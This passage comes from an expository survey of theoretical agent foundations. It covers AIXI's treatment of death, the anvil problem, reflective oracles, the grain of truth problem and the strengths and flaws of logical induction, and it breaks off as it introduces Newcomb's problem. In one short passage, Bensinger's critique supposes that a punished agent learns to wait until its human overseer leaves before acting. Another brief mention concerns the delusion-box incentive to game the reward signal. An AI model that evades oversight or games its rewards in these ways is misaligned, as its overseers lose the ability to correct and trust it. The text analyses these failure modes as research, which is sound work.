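AIXI can represent its own death, although Hutter didn't design it to. As we saw with Solomonoff induction, some programs print a string and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies. If two observations are possible after an action, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of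 dying. AIXI chooses each action in response to the latest observation, so if no observation comes, it never acts again.

They proved that this is equivalent to a permanent death with a reward of 0. In an otherwise identical environment, the missing 10 per cent becomes the probability of a new observation, "dead", which then repeats for ever with a reward of 0. The steps after death add zero to a policy's value in the new environment, and in the old one they are absent, so they also add nothing. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments. AIXI acts as if death had a reward of 0, although its definition doesn't specify a reward for death.

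The zero point of a reward scale should not affect how an agent ranks its policies. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the value of every policy normally falls by 1 and their order stays the same, just as switching from Celsius to kelvins doesn't change which day is warmest. But we can't subtract 1 from rewards the agent never receives. Suppose an agent on a cliff path will get 0.6 at every step forever if it stays on the path, and will certainly die if it jumps.

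| | Original rewards | All rewards lowered by 1 | Lowered by 1, including an explicit reward for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the path | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Jump | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With the original rewards, the agent stays on the path. After the shift it jumps, because death has a value of zero, which is higher than −0.4. Martin and colleagues proved a general version of this result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever some alternative has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes the first opportunity to die.

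Smaller shifts change how much risk the agent accepts. Suppose it can also take a shortcut that has a 20 per cent chance of killing it at once and otherwise leads to a reward of 0.9 at every step. The shortcut is worth 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72 and the safe path 0.6, so the agent takes the shortcut. If we add 1 to all rewards, the shortcut is worth 0.8 · 1.9 = 1.52 and the safe path 1.6, so the agent stays on the path.

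In each case the agent does exactly what its criterion requires. The easy fix is to make death an explicit outcome with its own reward, as in the last column, but then the designer has to decide how bad death is. Martin and colleagues suggest that the sensitivity might be useful. An agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself as soon as it could, which might stop it from improving itself into something dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent would bring its own risks.

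AIXI also has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can learn only while it is alive. Suppose it initially considers two worlds equally likely, a dangerous one where every step carries a 1 per cent chance of death and an otherwise identical safe one where it never dies. The probability of surviving 500 steps is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, in the dangerous world and 1 in the safe world, so after surviving that long AIXI considers the safe world about 150 times as likely. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying, on the path it actually takes, tends to zero whatever the true chance is.

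An outside observer would draw the same conclusion from 500 safe steps but, unlike the agent, would see the death and could then correct the mistake. An AIXI becomes convinced that it is immortal only if it keeps taking risks and surviving. If it always avoids the edge of a cliff, it gets no evidence that falling is harmless, so it can go on believing that a fall would kill it.

### The anvil and the trade

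Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards. Even if the program simulates a robot in great detail, the robot's next action comes from outside the simulation. No hypothesis contains AIXI itself, because the hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't. Critics worry that an AIXI controlling a robot might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because it could predict that its camera would break but not that it would stop thinking.

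Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, uses an imaginary debate to argue that punishing the robot whenever it lifts the anvil is an unreliable remedy. The agent would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, and they may overlook an unfamiliar threat. Small punishments would not deter it from testing whether a huge reward lies at the bottom of a cliff. It might also notice that punishments come only when a human hand is near the button, and wait until the human has left.

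Another remedy is to include programs that stop, but AIXI's hypotheses already include them. Bensinger replies that a program that prints everything seen so far and then stops will usually be longer than one that continues, because it needs an extra instruction that no past observation supports. Being burned repeatedly by a toaster, for example, gives no reason to expect that using it again will end all experience. AIXI can therefore represent death as missing probability, but it has no particular reason to expect an anvil to kill it.

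AIXI specialists gave several answers. One said that any learner, including a child, may not know that something is deadly before trying it, whether or not it understands its own algorithm. Another thought that suitable experience could bring AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying close to 1, but wanted a proof or disproof. Orseau pointed out in his interview with MIRI that the robot's sensors and motors are part of its environment even if its mind isn't. AIXI can therefore predict that an anvil will destroy them and end its rewards. This answer assumes that nothing can interfere with the brain itself, but Orseau noted that a program is even easier to tamper with than a human brain.

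Hutter answered that people believed in immaterial souls for thousands of years, and most of them didn't kill themselves by accident. But people also feel pain, and people who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. A designer could build in an equivalent of pain by lowering the reward whenever the robot's body is at risk.

Cole Wyeth proposed a different change, in which AIXI works out what it would have chosen and compares this with what it sees its body do. Suppose that engineers hold a magnet near the robot's circuits, and its arm moves right when AIXI would have moved it left. The usual version of AIXI accepts the recorded move as its own. Wyeth's version can learn that magnets corrupt its actions, and perhaps infer that an anvil would corrupt them permanently, though the argument for that inference is still informal. Wyeth proved that if the interference is computable, this agent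 does as well as an ordinary AIXI for which the interference is part of the environment.

Nate Soares devised a game whose outcome depends on the agent's own program. A robot carries cargo worth $1, and another robot, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if it can be sure the first robot will keep its side of the bargain. Omega can't simulate a large program, so it reads the first eight registers of the robot's memory and looks for a short routine that drops the cargo and then waits. A simple handwritten program can win the $100. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, never wins, however often it plays. Its actions go to a single output register, so it can't replace its own program with the routine Omega looks for.

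Soares designed the game to show the failure clearly, and also gave a more realistic example. Two machines get 2 points each if they cooperate. One of them can earn 3 by exploiting the other, but working out how takes a lot of computation, which heats it up. A cautious partner that detects the heat will refuse to cooperate, leaving each with 1. An agent that understood this would stop computing to stay cool, but AIXItl can't stop because it runs through a vast number of programs at every step.

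One commenter suggested letting AIXItl write whole programs for the robot, with a backup that restores AIXItl after each one finishes. Soares had already considered connecting AIXItl's output to its source code. He objected that the result would no longer be AIXItl, and that the theorems about AIXItl would not establish whether its successor could still model the world.

Wyeth replied that adversaries who read an agent's code are very rare. A patient would also do badly if her doctor treated her only when a brain scan showed a certain pattern, and an agent might need only some control over which thoughts to pursue. Wyeth also objected that nobody can read AIXI's code, because an uncomputable agent has none. This objection doesn't apply to AIXItl, which has code and is the agent Soares analyzed in the game.

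Wyeth once offered rebuttals to almost every criticism of AIXI, but later said this drastically overstated the case. Wyeth now thinks many criticisms are roughly right but too informal to show exactly when and why AIXI fails. A precise account of the failures might also show what an agent needs in order to understand and improve itself.

### Putting actions and observations in one sequence

Wyeth and Hutter tried to supply such an account for the simplest way of putting AIXI inside its world. Ordinary AIXI predicts observations and rewards but takes its own actions as given. Their "joint AIXI" uses the universal prior to predict actions, observations and rewards as one sequence, as if the same laws produced the agent's choices and everything else. It then picks the actions after which the prior predicts the most reward. Researchers had often assumed this would fail, but apparently nobody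 had analysed it in detail.

The change makes the agent treat its own actions as evidence about the world. When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to the reward predictions of programs that would have predicted that action. It therefore reasons like an evidential decision theorist, at least about its next action.

Wyeth and Hutter tested it in what may be the simplest possible environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. Ordinary AIXI predicts the rewards well because, by dominance, the probability it gives to the whole series of rewards never falls below the starting weight of the hypothesis that rewards copy actions.

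Joint AIXI lacks this protection because each of its hypotheses must also explain the actions, so it can't simply adopt the rule that rewards copy actions. By the theorem on selected bits, the probability it gives to the whole series of rewards tends to zero for some sequences of actions. At infinitely many steps, it assigns a substantial probability to the sequence ending just before the reward.

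In this proof, an adversary chooses the actions to defeat the predictor. Wyeth and Hutter assumed this worst case because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to prove anything about those choices. But joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and it may never choose the ones that defeat the predictor. If it settled on always choosing 1, for example, the history would become an endless string of ones, which the universal prior learns to predict. Wyeth and Hutter proved only that the usual guarantee is missing, and they say they do not know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

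Normalising the prior, which fixed the same failure in Solomonoff induction, restores learning here if the environment is deterministic. Whatever the agent does, the probability it gives to the observation and reward that follow tends to 1. As with ordinary AIXI, this guarantee doesn't cover actions the agent never takes. Normalising also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as death, so the agent can't expect its experience to stop, though it can still expect an endless run of zero rewards.

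### An oracle for questions about itself

AIXI is not among its own hypotheses because it is harder to compute than any of them. Adding more powerful programs to the hypotheses doesn't solve this by itself, because the best agent for the expanded set is again harder to compute than anything in it. Two agents that try to predict each other have a similar problem. If each simulates the other, the first must simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

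*Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced a way around this problem. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't answer alone. *Embedded Agency* compares it to a book of answers. An ordinary oracle can't answer every question about programs that consult it. Answering the rest takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult that oracle itself.

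A program can query the oracle on whether any program, including itself, will output 1 with a probability above p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return yes or no at random.

This permission to answer at random prevents a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always said yes, the program would never output 1, and the answer would be wrong. If the oracle said yes 70 per cent of the time, the program would output 1 only 30 per cent of the time, and the oracle should always have said no. The oracle can be consistent only if it says yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the only case in which the oracle may answer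 at random.

With such an oracle, agents can reason about each other without an infinite regress. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The oracle's only consistent answers have each player show heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only her own strategy. *Reflective Oracles* shows that the connection with Nash equilibria holds much more generally.

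*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) applied the idea to AIXI by forming a Bayesian mixture of all the environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. A program with the same oracle can also compute the mixture, so the agent's hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself.

The title refers to a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. A player in a long game learns to predict her opponents if her prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some weight to what they actually do. But if her opponents are reasoning about her in the same way, it is hard to find a set of strategies that includes every player's best response to beliefs about that set. One small set that works is for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting in any round but both do better if both cooperate.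 Each strategy in the set cooperates until some round and defects from then on, or earlier if anybody has already defected. A player who is fairly sure that her opponent will first defect in round 50 may do best to defect in round 49, and that strategy is also in the set. But the set contains almost nothing else, and for decades mathematicians mostly proved that larger sets would not work.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) completed the solution in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their set contains every computable strategy and best responses to every reasonable prior over the set. Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, the proof requires Thompson sampling, which means acting for a while on one randomly chosen hypothesis. Wyeth and colleagues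 also used the oracle to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy.

All of this is limit-computable, which means that an ordinary computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although it cannot determine when that has happened. Wyeth and Hutter note that nobody has proved this for the original AIXI without allowing some error, so the version that can reason about equally powerful agents may also be easier to approximate.

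Bensinger complained that two identical AIXIs could never learn about themselves by watching each other. A person who sees what a drug does to somebody else can conclude that it might do the same to her, but AIXI doesn't regard itself as one mind among many. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses part of this complaint with agents that use a reflective oracle and predict their own actions as well as the rest of the world. Two similar agents take fewer bits to describe together than two unrelated ones, so a universal prior over whole worlds gives more weight to worlds in which other agents resemble the agent making the predictions. That agent can then use what it knows about itself to predict the others.

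Reflective oracles do not solve several of the earlier problems. An agent with an oracle that maximises its reward signal still has an incentive to use the delusion box. It also has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would respond to an offer of faster hardware. Wyeth and Hutter consider this the main limitation, because it leaves open how such an agent would treat its own improvement. The theory also works only if every agent consults the same oracle, but there are many reflective oracles and nobody has found a reason to prefer one. For example, if two drivers must each choose a side of the road, one oracle can put both on the left and another can put both on the right.

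Orseau and Ring went further and removed the boundary between agent and world. In their framework, the agent is a block of memory somewhere in the environment, and the question is which initial contents of that block lead to the best future. The rest of the environment can read, damage or copy the block. Orseau admitted to MIRI that the framework applies to stones as well as agents and is hard to work with, but said the real world was the reason. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be a useful theory of intelligence.

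## Does a logical inductor reason well about mathematics?

A person can be unsure of something because she lacks evidence or because she hasn't had time to think. She can't work out how a hidden coin landed just by thinking about it. She could calculate whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, but until she does, she is uncertain about that too. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call the second kind of uncertainty logical uncertainty. AIXI doesn't have it, because it has unlimited time to calculate.

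Ordinary probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. In standard logic, any statement implies a truth of mathematics, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and she must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to every other theorem, however hard it is to prove. The statistician I. J. Good pointed this out in 1950. Immunity to Dutch books requires the same certainty, because if she is any less sure, a bookie who has calculated the digit can sell her bets that are bound to lose.

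No computer could meet this standard, even with unlimited time for each answer. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers probabilities that are coherent and give certainty to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A computer that could calculate them could go through the sentences of arithmetic one at a time, adding either the sentence or its negation to a list so that the whole list kept a probability above zero. The list would give a consistent answer to every question of arithmetic, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no computer can produce such a list.

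### A stock market for theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the impossible standard with one based on a stock market. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents their theory as one answer to the problem. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. If it charges 10 cents for "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", it gives that sentence a probability of 10 per cent. A deductive process keeps a growing list of proved theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner must price sentences sensibly before they reach the list.

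A trader is a rule that issues orders to buy and sell each day, depending on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if a computer can work out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Since we may not yet know which sentences are true, we value a trader's shares in every plausible world, meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that the theorems listed so far do not rule out. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A series of prices meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

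Suppose a reasoner always charges 50 cents for a share in "the first decimal digit of π is a 1", and a proof of the sentence appears on day 100. A trader that buys one share every day risks at most $49.50, the amount it has spent by day 99 and would lose if the sentence were false. From day 100 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader's profit is $550 by day 1,100 and keeps growing, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor.

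Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms imply that at least one of two sentences is true but settle neither. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process has proved that at least one is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The definition also requires that a trader's orders change smoothly with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or more. If the trader's orders have to change gradually, there is some price between buying and selling at which it does nothing.

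### Prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any deductive process, a computer can calculate the prices of a logical inductor. Their algorithm simulates its own opponents. It works through a list of all efficiently computable traders and on day n includes the first n of them. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could push the trader's losses beyond it. Trader number k appears once with a budget of $1, once with a budget of $2 and so on, and the algorithm multiplies the orders of the version with budget b by 2^(−k−b). All these orders added together form the order of a single trading firm. The most the firm can ever lose is

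Σ 2^(−k−b) · b = 2 dollars.

The algorithm then looks for prices at which the firm can't make money. A rule could raise the price of each sentence the firm would buy and lower the price of each one it would sell, keeping every price between zero and $1. Because the firm's orders change smoothly with the prices, so do the rule's adjustments. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At these prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. The algorithm searches by brute force for fractions close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so its total gain never reaches $1.

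Trader number 3, with a budget of $10, cannot exploit the market by making unlimited profits. The firm has a 1/8,192 share in this trader's trades, and the rest of the firm loses at most $2. Since the whole firm makes less than $1, its share of the trader's profit is less than $3, and the trader's full profit stays below 3 · 8,192 dollars, or $24,576. For trader number 1,000 with the same budget, the corresponding limit has more than 300 digits. If only traders far down the list can detect a pattern, prices may fail to reflect it for a very long time.

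Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. The inductor only searches for prices that the firm can't beat, without ever evaluating the arguments for a sentence.

### Twelve out of seventeen

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 requirements for good reasoning about mathematics that philosophers and computer scientists had proposed over decades. They designed the criterion to satisfy only the first and the twelfth, and proved that requirements 2 to 11 follow from it.

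| | Requirement | Does a logical inductor meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A computer can calculate the probabilities | Yes |
| 2 | The beliefs become fully coherent in the limit | Yes |
| 3 | They are roughly coherent before that | Yes |
| 4 | Unpredictable claims get the probability that matches how often similar claims are true | Yes |
| 5 | Claims given 80 per cent are true about 80 per cent of the time | Yes |
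| 6 | The reasoner is not certain of anything without proof | Yes |
| 7 | Every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list gets some probability | Yes |
| 8 | With enough time, the reasoner predicts data as well as Solomonoff's universal prior | Yes |
| 9 | Conditional probabilities behave approximately as Bayes's rule requires | Yes |
| 10 | The reasoner knows what it believes | Yes |
| 11 | It expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Yes |
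| 12 | Nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice | Yes |
| 13 | Seeing every case of a general claim leads to certainty about the claim | No |
| 14 | The method is fast enough to use | No |
| 15 | It concentrates on the claims that matter for a decision | No |
| 16 | It gives sensible answers about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood | Unclear |
| 17 | Old evidence can support a new theory | Unclear |

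Most of the proofs show that a trader would get rich if the requirement failed. An example for number 4 is a series of claims that certain very late digits of π are 7s, with positions that grow so fast that the digits take far too long to calculate. If there is no efficient way to predict these digits, the inductor's price for the nth claim on day n tends to 10 cents. If the price stayed at 30 cents instead, a trader could sell a share in one claim, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then sell a share in a later one. About one share in ten would cost the trader a dollar, so it would gain 20 cents per share on average.

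The inductor also learns how claims are related. Each position has ten claims, one for each possible digit, and exactly one is true. The sum of their prices on the relevant day approaches $1, even as other information raises some prices and lowers others. If the sum stayed at $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each claim, collect $1.10 and later pay out exactly $1.

When every claim in a series is a theorem, the inductor can become confident in the claims long before their proofs are found. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although no single proof covers all inputs. Running the program on input n would prove the claim for that input, but might take until day 10^n. The inductor's price for the claim on day n still tends to $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved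 formulas after checking enough of them.

Theorem 5, on calibration, has an important qualification, because many claims can depend on the same fact. Suppose one late digit of π decides the first claim, another decides the next 10, another the next 100, and so on, with the claims in each group true if their digit is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every claim a probability of 50 per cent. But if the 1,000 claims in the fourth group are all true, at least 90 per cent of the claims so far are true. If the 10,000 claims in the next group are all false, that share drops to 10 per cent or less. For a series like this, the theorem guarantees only that the average error returns close to zero again and again.

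A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about its own prices. Take a series of sentences, each true exactly when its own price on a given day is below 80 cents. The prices on those days tend to 80 cents, and come so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents they will fall on. The inductor also learns to rely on its later probabilities. On the assumption that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95 per cent, it learns to give the sentence at least about 95 per cent now.

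Under number 6, the price of a sentence that the axioms leave open never tends to zero or to $1. If it sank towards zero, a trader could spend 50 cents on the sentence once a share cost less than 50 cents, 25 cents once a share cost less than 25 cents, and so on. The trader would risk only $1 in total but get at least one share each time, and there is always a plausible world in which the sentence is true and every share pays out. By a related argument, the prices in the limit give every string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal prior gives it. They improve on the universal prior by also giving some probability to complete and consistent answers to all questions of arithmetic.

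Numbers 14 and 15 are more practical. The algorithm takes far too long to run. Allowing the traders less computing time would make the inductor faster but worse at detecting patterns. The inductor also doesn't choose what to think about, which is one reason an agent needs more than a logical inductor to make good decisions.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the last two cases interesting but unclear. In the first, mathematicians can say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, although in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. In the second, astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, yet rightly counted it as strong evidence for general relativity. It is hard to see how old evidence could support a new theory for an ideal Bayesian, who would have considered every theory from the start and used the evidence as soon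 as it came in.

### A kind of generalising that no computer can do

Number 13 comes from the logician Haim Gaifman, who proposed in 1964 that a reasoner should approach certainty about a general claim as it sees more and more of the cases. This is close to what most people mean by induction. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no method can satisfy numbers 1, 2 and 13 together. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that even a very weak form of number 2 leads to a contradiction when combined with number 6. No computer can approximate beliefs that are non-dogmatic, weakly coherent and able to generalise in Gaifman's sense, even with unlimited time to improve the approximation.

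Mercier and colleagues prove a related result that shows where the problem comes from. They use a stronger form of the requirement, in which the probability that every number has some property must equal the limit of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Suppose a computer can check the property for any given number. If every number has it, each case is a theorem with probability 1, so the general claim must also have probability 1. If some number lacks it, that is also a theorem, so the general claim has probability 0. We can then repeat the argument for claims with one more "for every" or "there is", and so on, until every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. If a computer could approximate these probabilities in the limit, a formula of arithmetic could define them, and so could define truth in arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved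 that no formula of arithmetic can do this, so no computer can approximate these probabilities in the limit.

This limits what a logical inductor can believe about its own axioms. Suppose that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and choose any computable function f, however fast it grows. As n increases, the inductor's probability on day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols tends to 1. But its probability that there is no such proof of any length converges to a value below 1, because the axioms do not settle whether one exists. A person might well be more confident after seeing so many cases, but requiring certainty in the limit about this and every similar claim means giving up either coherence or computability.

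### A billion days of nonsense

A logical inductor's successes are almost all in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if we change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. We could set every price to zero on each of the first billion days. This is because the criterion rules out only unlimited profits, and no trader can make one in a finite number of days.

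The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about a logical inductor's beliefs on any particular day. A logical inductor could be certain today that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and equally certain that it is a 3. It could have no sensible beliefs until long after its users' lifetimes. This property of logical inductors conflicts more clearly than any other with the motivating intuition that a good reasoner has reasonable beliefs while it is still waiting for proofs.

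Even if nobody tampers with the prices, they may be incoherent at first. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an inductor whose prices on day 17 are 1 cent for one sentence and 12 cents for the claim that this sentence and another are both true. The usual formula for conditional probability divides the 12 cents by the 1 cent, which would make the second sentence 1,200 per cent likely if the first is true. They therefore cap conditional probabilities at 100 per cent.

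The criterion sets no deadline by which the inductor must believe each theorem, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computer could calculate such deadlines for all theorems. Suppose a computer could name, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the price would always be within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the price is still too low. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't, the price settles somewhere below $1, so the second search succeeds once it tries a small enough margin. Either way, we would get the right answer in a finite time. But no computer can decide in general which sentences are theorems, for much the same reason that none can decide which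 programs will eventually halt.

This second result is not really a fault of the criterion. The proof applies to any method whose prices can be calculated by a computer, tend to $1 for every theorem, and tend to a limit below $1 for every other sentence. For any computable deadline, such a method learns some theorems late. The proof doesn't rule out deadlines for narrower classes of sentences, such as claims about the digits of π, which a computer can always settle. The billion days of nonsense, however, are a fault of the criterion, because they result from forbidding only unlimited profits.

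Mercier and colleagues have a similar complaint about any probabilities that a computer can only approach in the limit. Statisticians also rely on theorems about infinitely large samples, but they usually know how quickly the error shrinks as the sample grows. Without such a rate, Mercier and colleagues write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". They would like a computable probability function that learns logic as it goes along. A logical inductor's daily prices come close to this, but they also lack a rate of convergence.

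### The average of two logical inductors

The average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows this, answering a question from Sam Eisenstat. One would expect the average of two good forecasters' forecasts to be good too, and the average of two universal priors, for example, is again a universal prior.

The counterexample starts with any logical inductor, which we can call the weak one, and a series of sentences about its prices. The nth sentence is true exactly when the weak inductor's price for it on day n is below 50 cents. As with the 80-cent sentences above, that price tends to the threshold, here 50 cents. The strong inductor is one that traders cannot exploit even if they have enough time to calculate the weak inductor's prices. Those traders can tell which sentences are true, so the strong inductor's prices must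 tend to $1 for the true sentences and to zero for the false ones.

| | Weak inductor | Strong inductor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sentence | about 50 cents | about $1 | about 75 cents |
| False sentence | about 50 cents | about 0 | about 25 cents |

A trader can exploit the average without difficult calculations. It buys a share whenever the price is near 75 cents, or sells one whenever the price is near 25 cents, then waits until the deductive process has settled that sentence before trading again. Every share it buys pays $1 and every share it sells pays nothing, so it makes about 25 cents per trade, or about $10 in 40 trades, and it can keep trading forever.

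Here the criterion seems right and the intuition wrong. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can tell from the average price which sentences are true. A forecaster whose 75 per cent predictions always came true, and whose 25 per cent predictions never did, ought to change her numbers. The example depends on one inductor being much stronger than the other. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* leaves open whether averaging would work for two inductors if traders couldn't exploit either one even by looking at the other's prices.

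### The final beliefs fail the test

The price of every sentence converges, because if it kept rising and falling by some fixed amount, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent, assign probability 1 to every theorem, and are what the inductor would believe after thinking for an infinite time. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that any reasoner whose prices never change fails the criterion. This includes a reasoner that has the limiting prices from the beginning, even though it ought to do at least as well as the inductor.

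Suppose the axioms imply nothing about the bits in an endless series. Two sentences describe the possible values of the first bit, four describe those of the first two bits, and 2^m describe those of the first m. For each m, exactly one of the 2^m sentences is true, and their prices must add up to $1, because a trader could otherwise profit from the difference. At least one of them therefore costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars.

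Each day, the trader sells everything it holds and spends $1 on the next sentence. Since the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it is never down by more than $1. At level 20, it reaches a sentence that costs less than a millionth of a dollar. Its dollar buys more than a million shares, which are worth over a million dollars in some plausible world. Later levels contain even cheaper sentences, so its possible winnings have no limit. A logical inductor can defeat this trader because the inductor's prices still change, and a sentence may become cheaper before the trader can sell it.

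No computer can calculate the final prices, so they would not count as a market under the original definition anyway. But the trader does not rely on this, and it defeats computable constant prices just as easily. We expect a reasoner to improve as it thinks, so it is strange that, by the criterion, the beliefs it approaches are worse than the series of beliefs leading to them. In 2026, one commenter in an online discussion gave this as their reason for abandoning logical induction.

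*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* concludes that the criterion is probably too strong, and suggests two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. One is to ignore a trader's winnings unless the worlds where they are unlimited have a total probability above zero. The trader above gets rich in a world where each new bit is the one the market prices lower. No finite description picks out this world. If a computer could list its bits, requirement 7 would keep the final prices of the sentences describing them above some fixed positive amount, which would limit the trader's winnings. It may be unreasonable to require that a market avoid exploitation in a world that nobody could specify.

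The other suggestion is to require that the trader's net worth grow towards infinity in some world. In its best world, the trader above is down by $1 on most days and is rich only on the rare days when it happens to hold the right sentence.

Eisenstat objected that constant prices would fail this weaker test too. Another trader could buy shares in a claim, then in that claim combined with a second, then in both combined with a third, and so on. It chooses the claims so that a share in the nth combination costs at most 2^(−n) dollars, and spends 2^(−n) dollars on those shares. It therefore gets at least one share each time and spends at most $1 in total. If all the claims are true, every share pays $1 and the trader's net worth grows without limit. When a new claim leaves the combination too expensive, the trader sells the shares for what it paid and tries a different claim. Eisenstat only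 sketched this argument. A full proof would also have to make the trader's orders change smoothly with the prices, which Eisenstat expected to be routine.

Abram Demski, who proved the 2013 impossibility result with Sawin, finds the failure of the final beliefs puzzling but far from damning. A logical inductor trusts its later opinions more than its present ones, which fits the idea that thinking improves beliefs. Demski thinks the mistake in the 2016 paper was instead to state the criterion for one deductive process at a time. Someone who knew in advance which theorems a process would prove could design prices to suit it, but that would be foreknowledge rather than induction. In his view, the interesting requirement is for a single method to meet the criterion for every deductive process.

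Demski also described a weaker criterion that allows constant prices. According to Demski, any method that meets this criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one for every deductive process. If that is right, we lose very little by using the original, stricter criterion. But Demski was reporting the theorem from memory, credited Eisenstat with most of the proof, and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. Demski had not yet written it up when a reader later asked about it.

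Requiring success with every deductive process would exclude a reasoner that had only memorised the answers for one of them. But a method that sets every price to zero for the first billion days under every process could still pass, because a finite number of bad days doesn't affect whether a method meets the criterion for any process.

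## Can decision theories be ranked without assuming one of them?

Traders' profits are a convincing test of a reasoner's probabilities because nobody disputes who ended up with the money. Checking whose followers get rich is a less convincing test of decision theories, because followers of the main theories disagree about how much a choice earns even when they agree about every dollar that changes hands.

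Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both tell an agent to weigh the possible outcomes of an act by their probabilities, but they use different probabilities. Let U(o) be the value of an outcome o to the agent, measured here in dollars. The value of an act a is then

EDT: Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

CDT: Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o).

P(o | a) is the probability of o given the news that the agent does a. The expression do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that we set the act to a and change only what the act causes. When a barometer's needle points to "fair", good weather is likely, but pushing the needle there doesn't make good weather more likely.

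The two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

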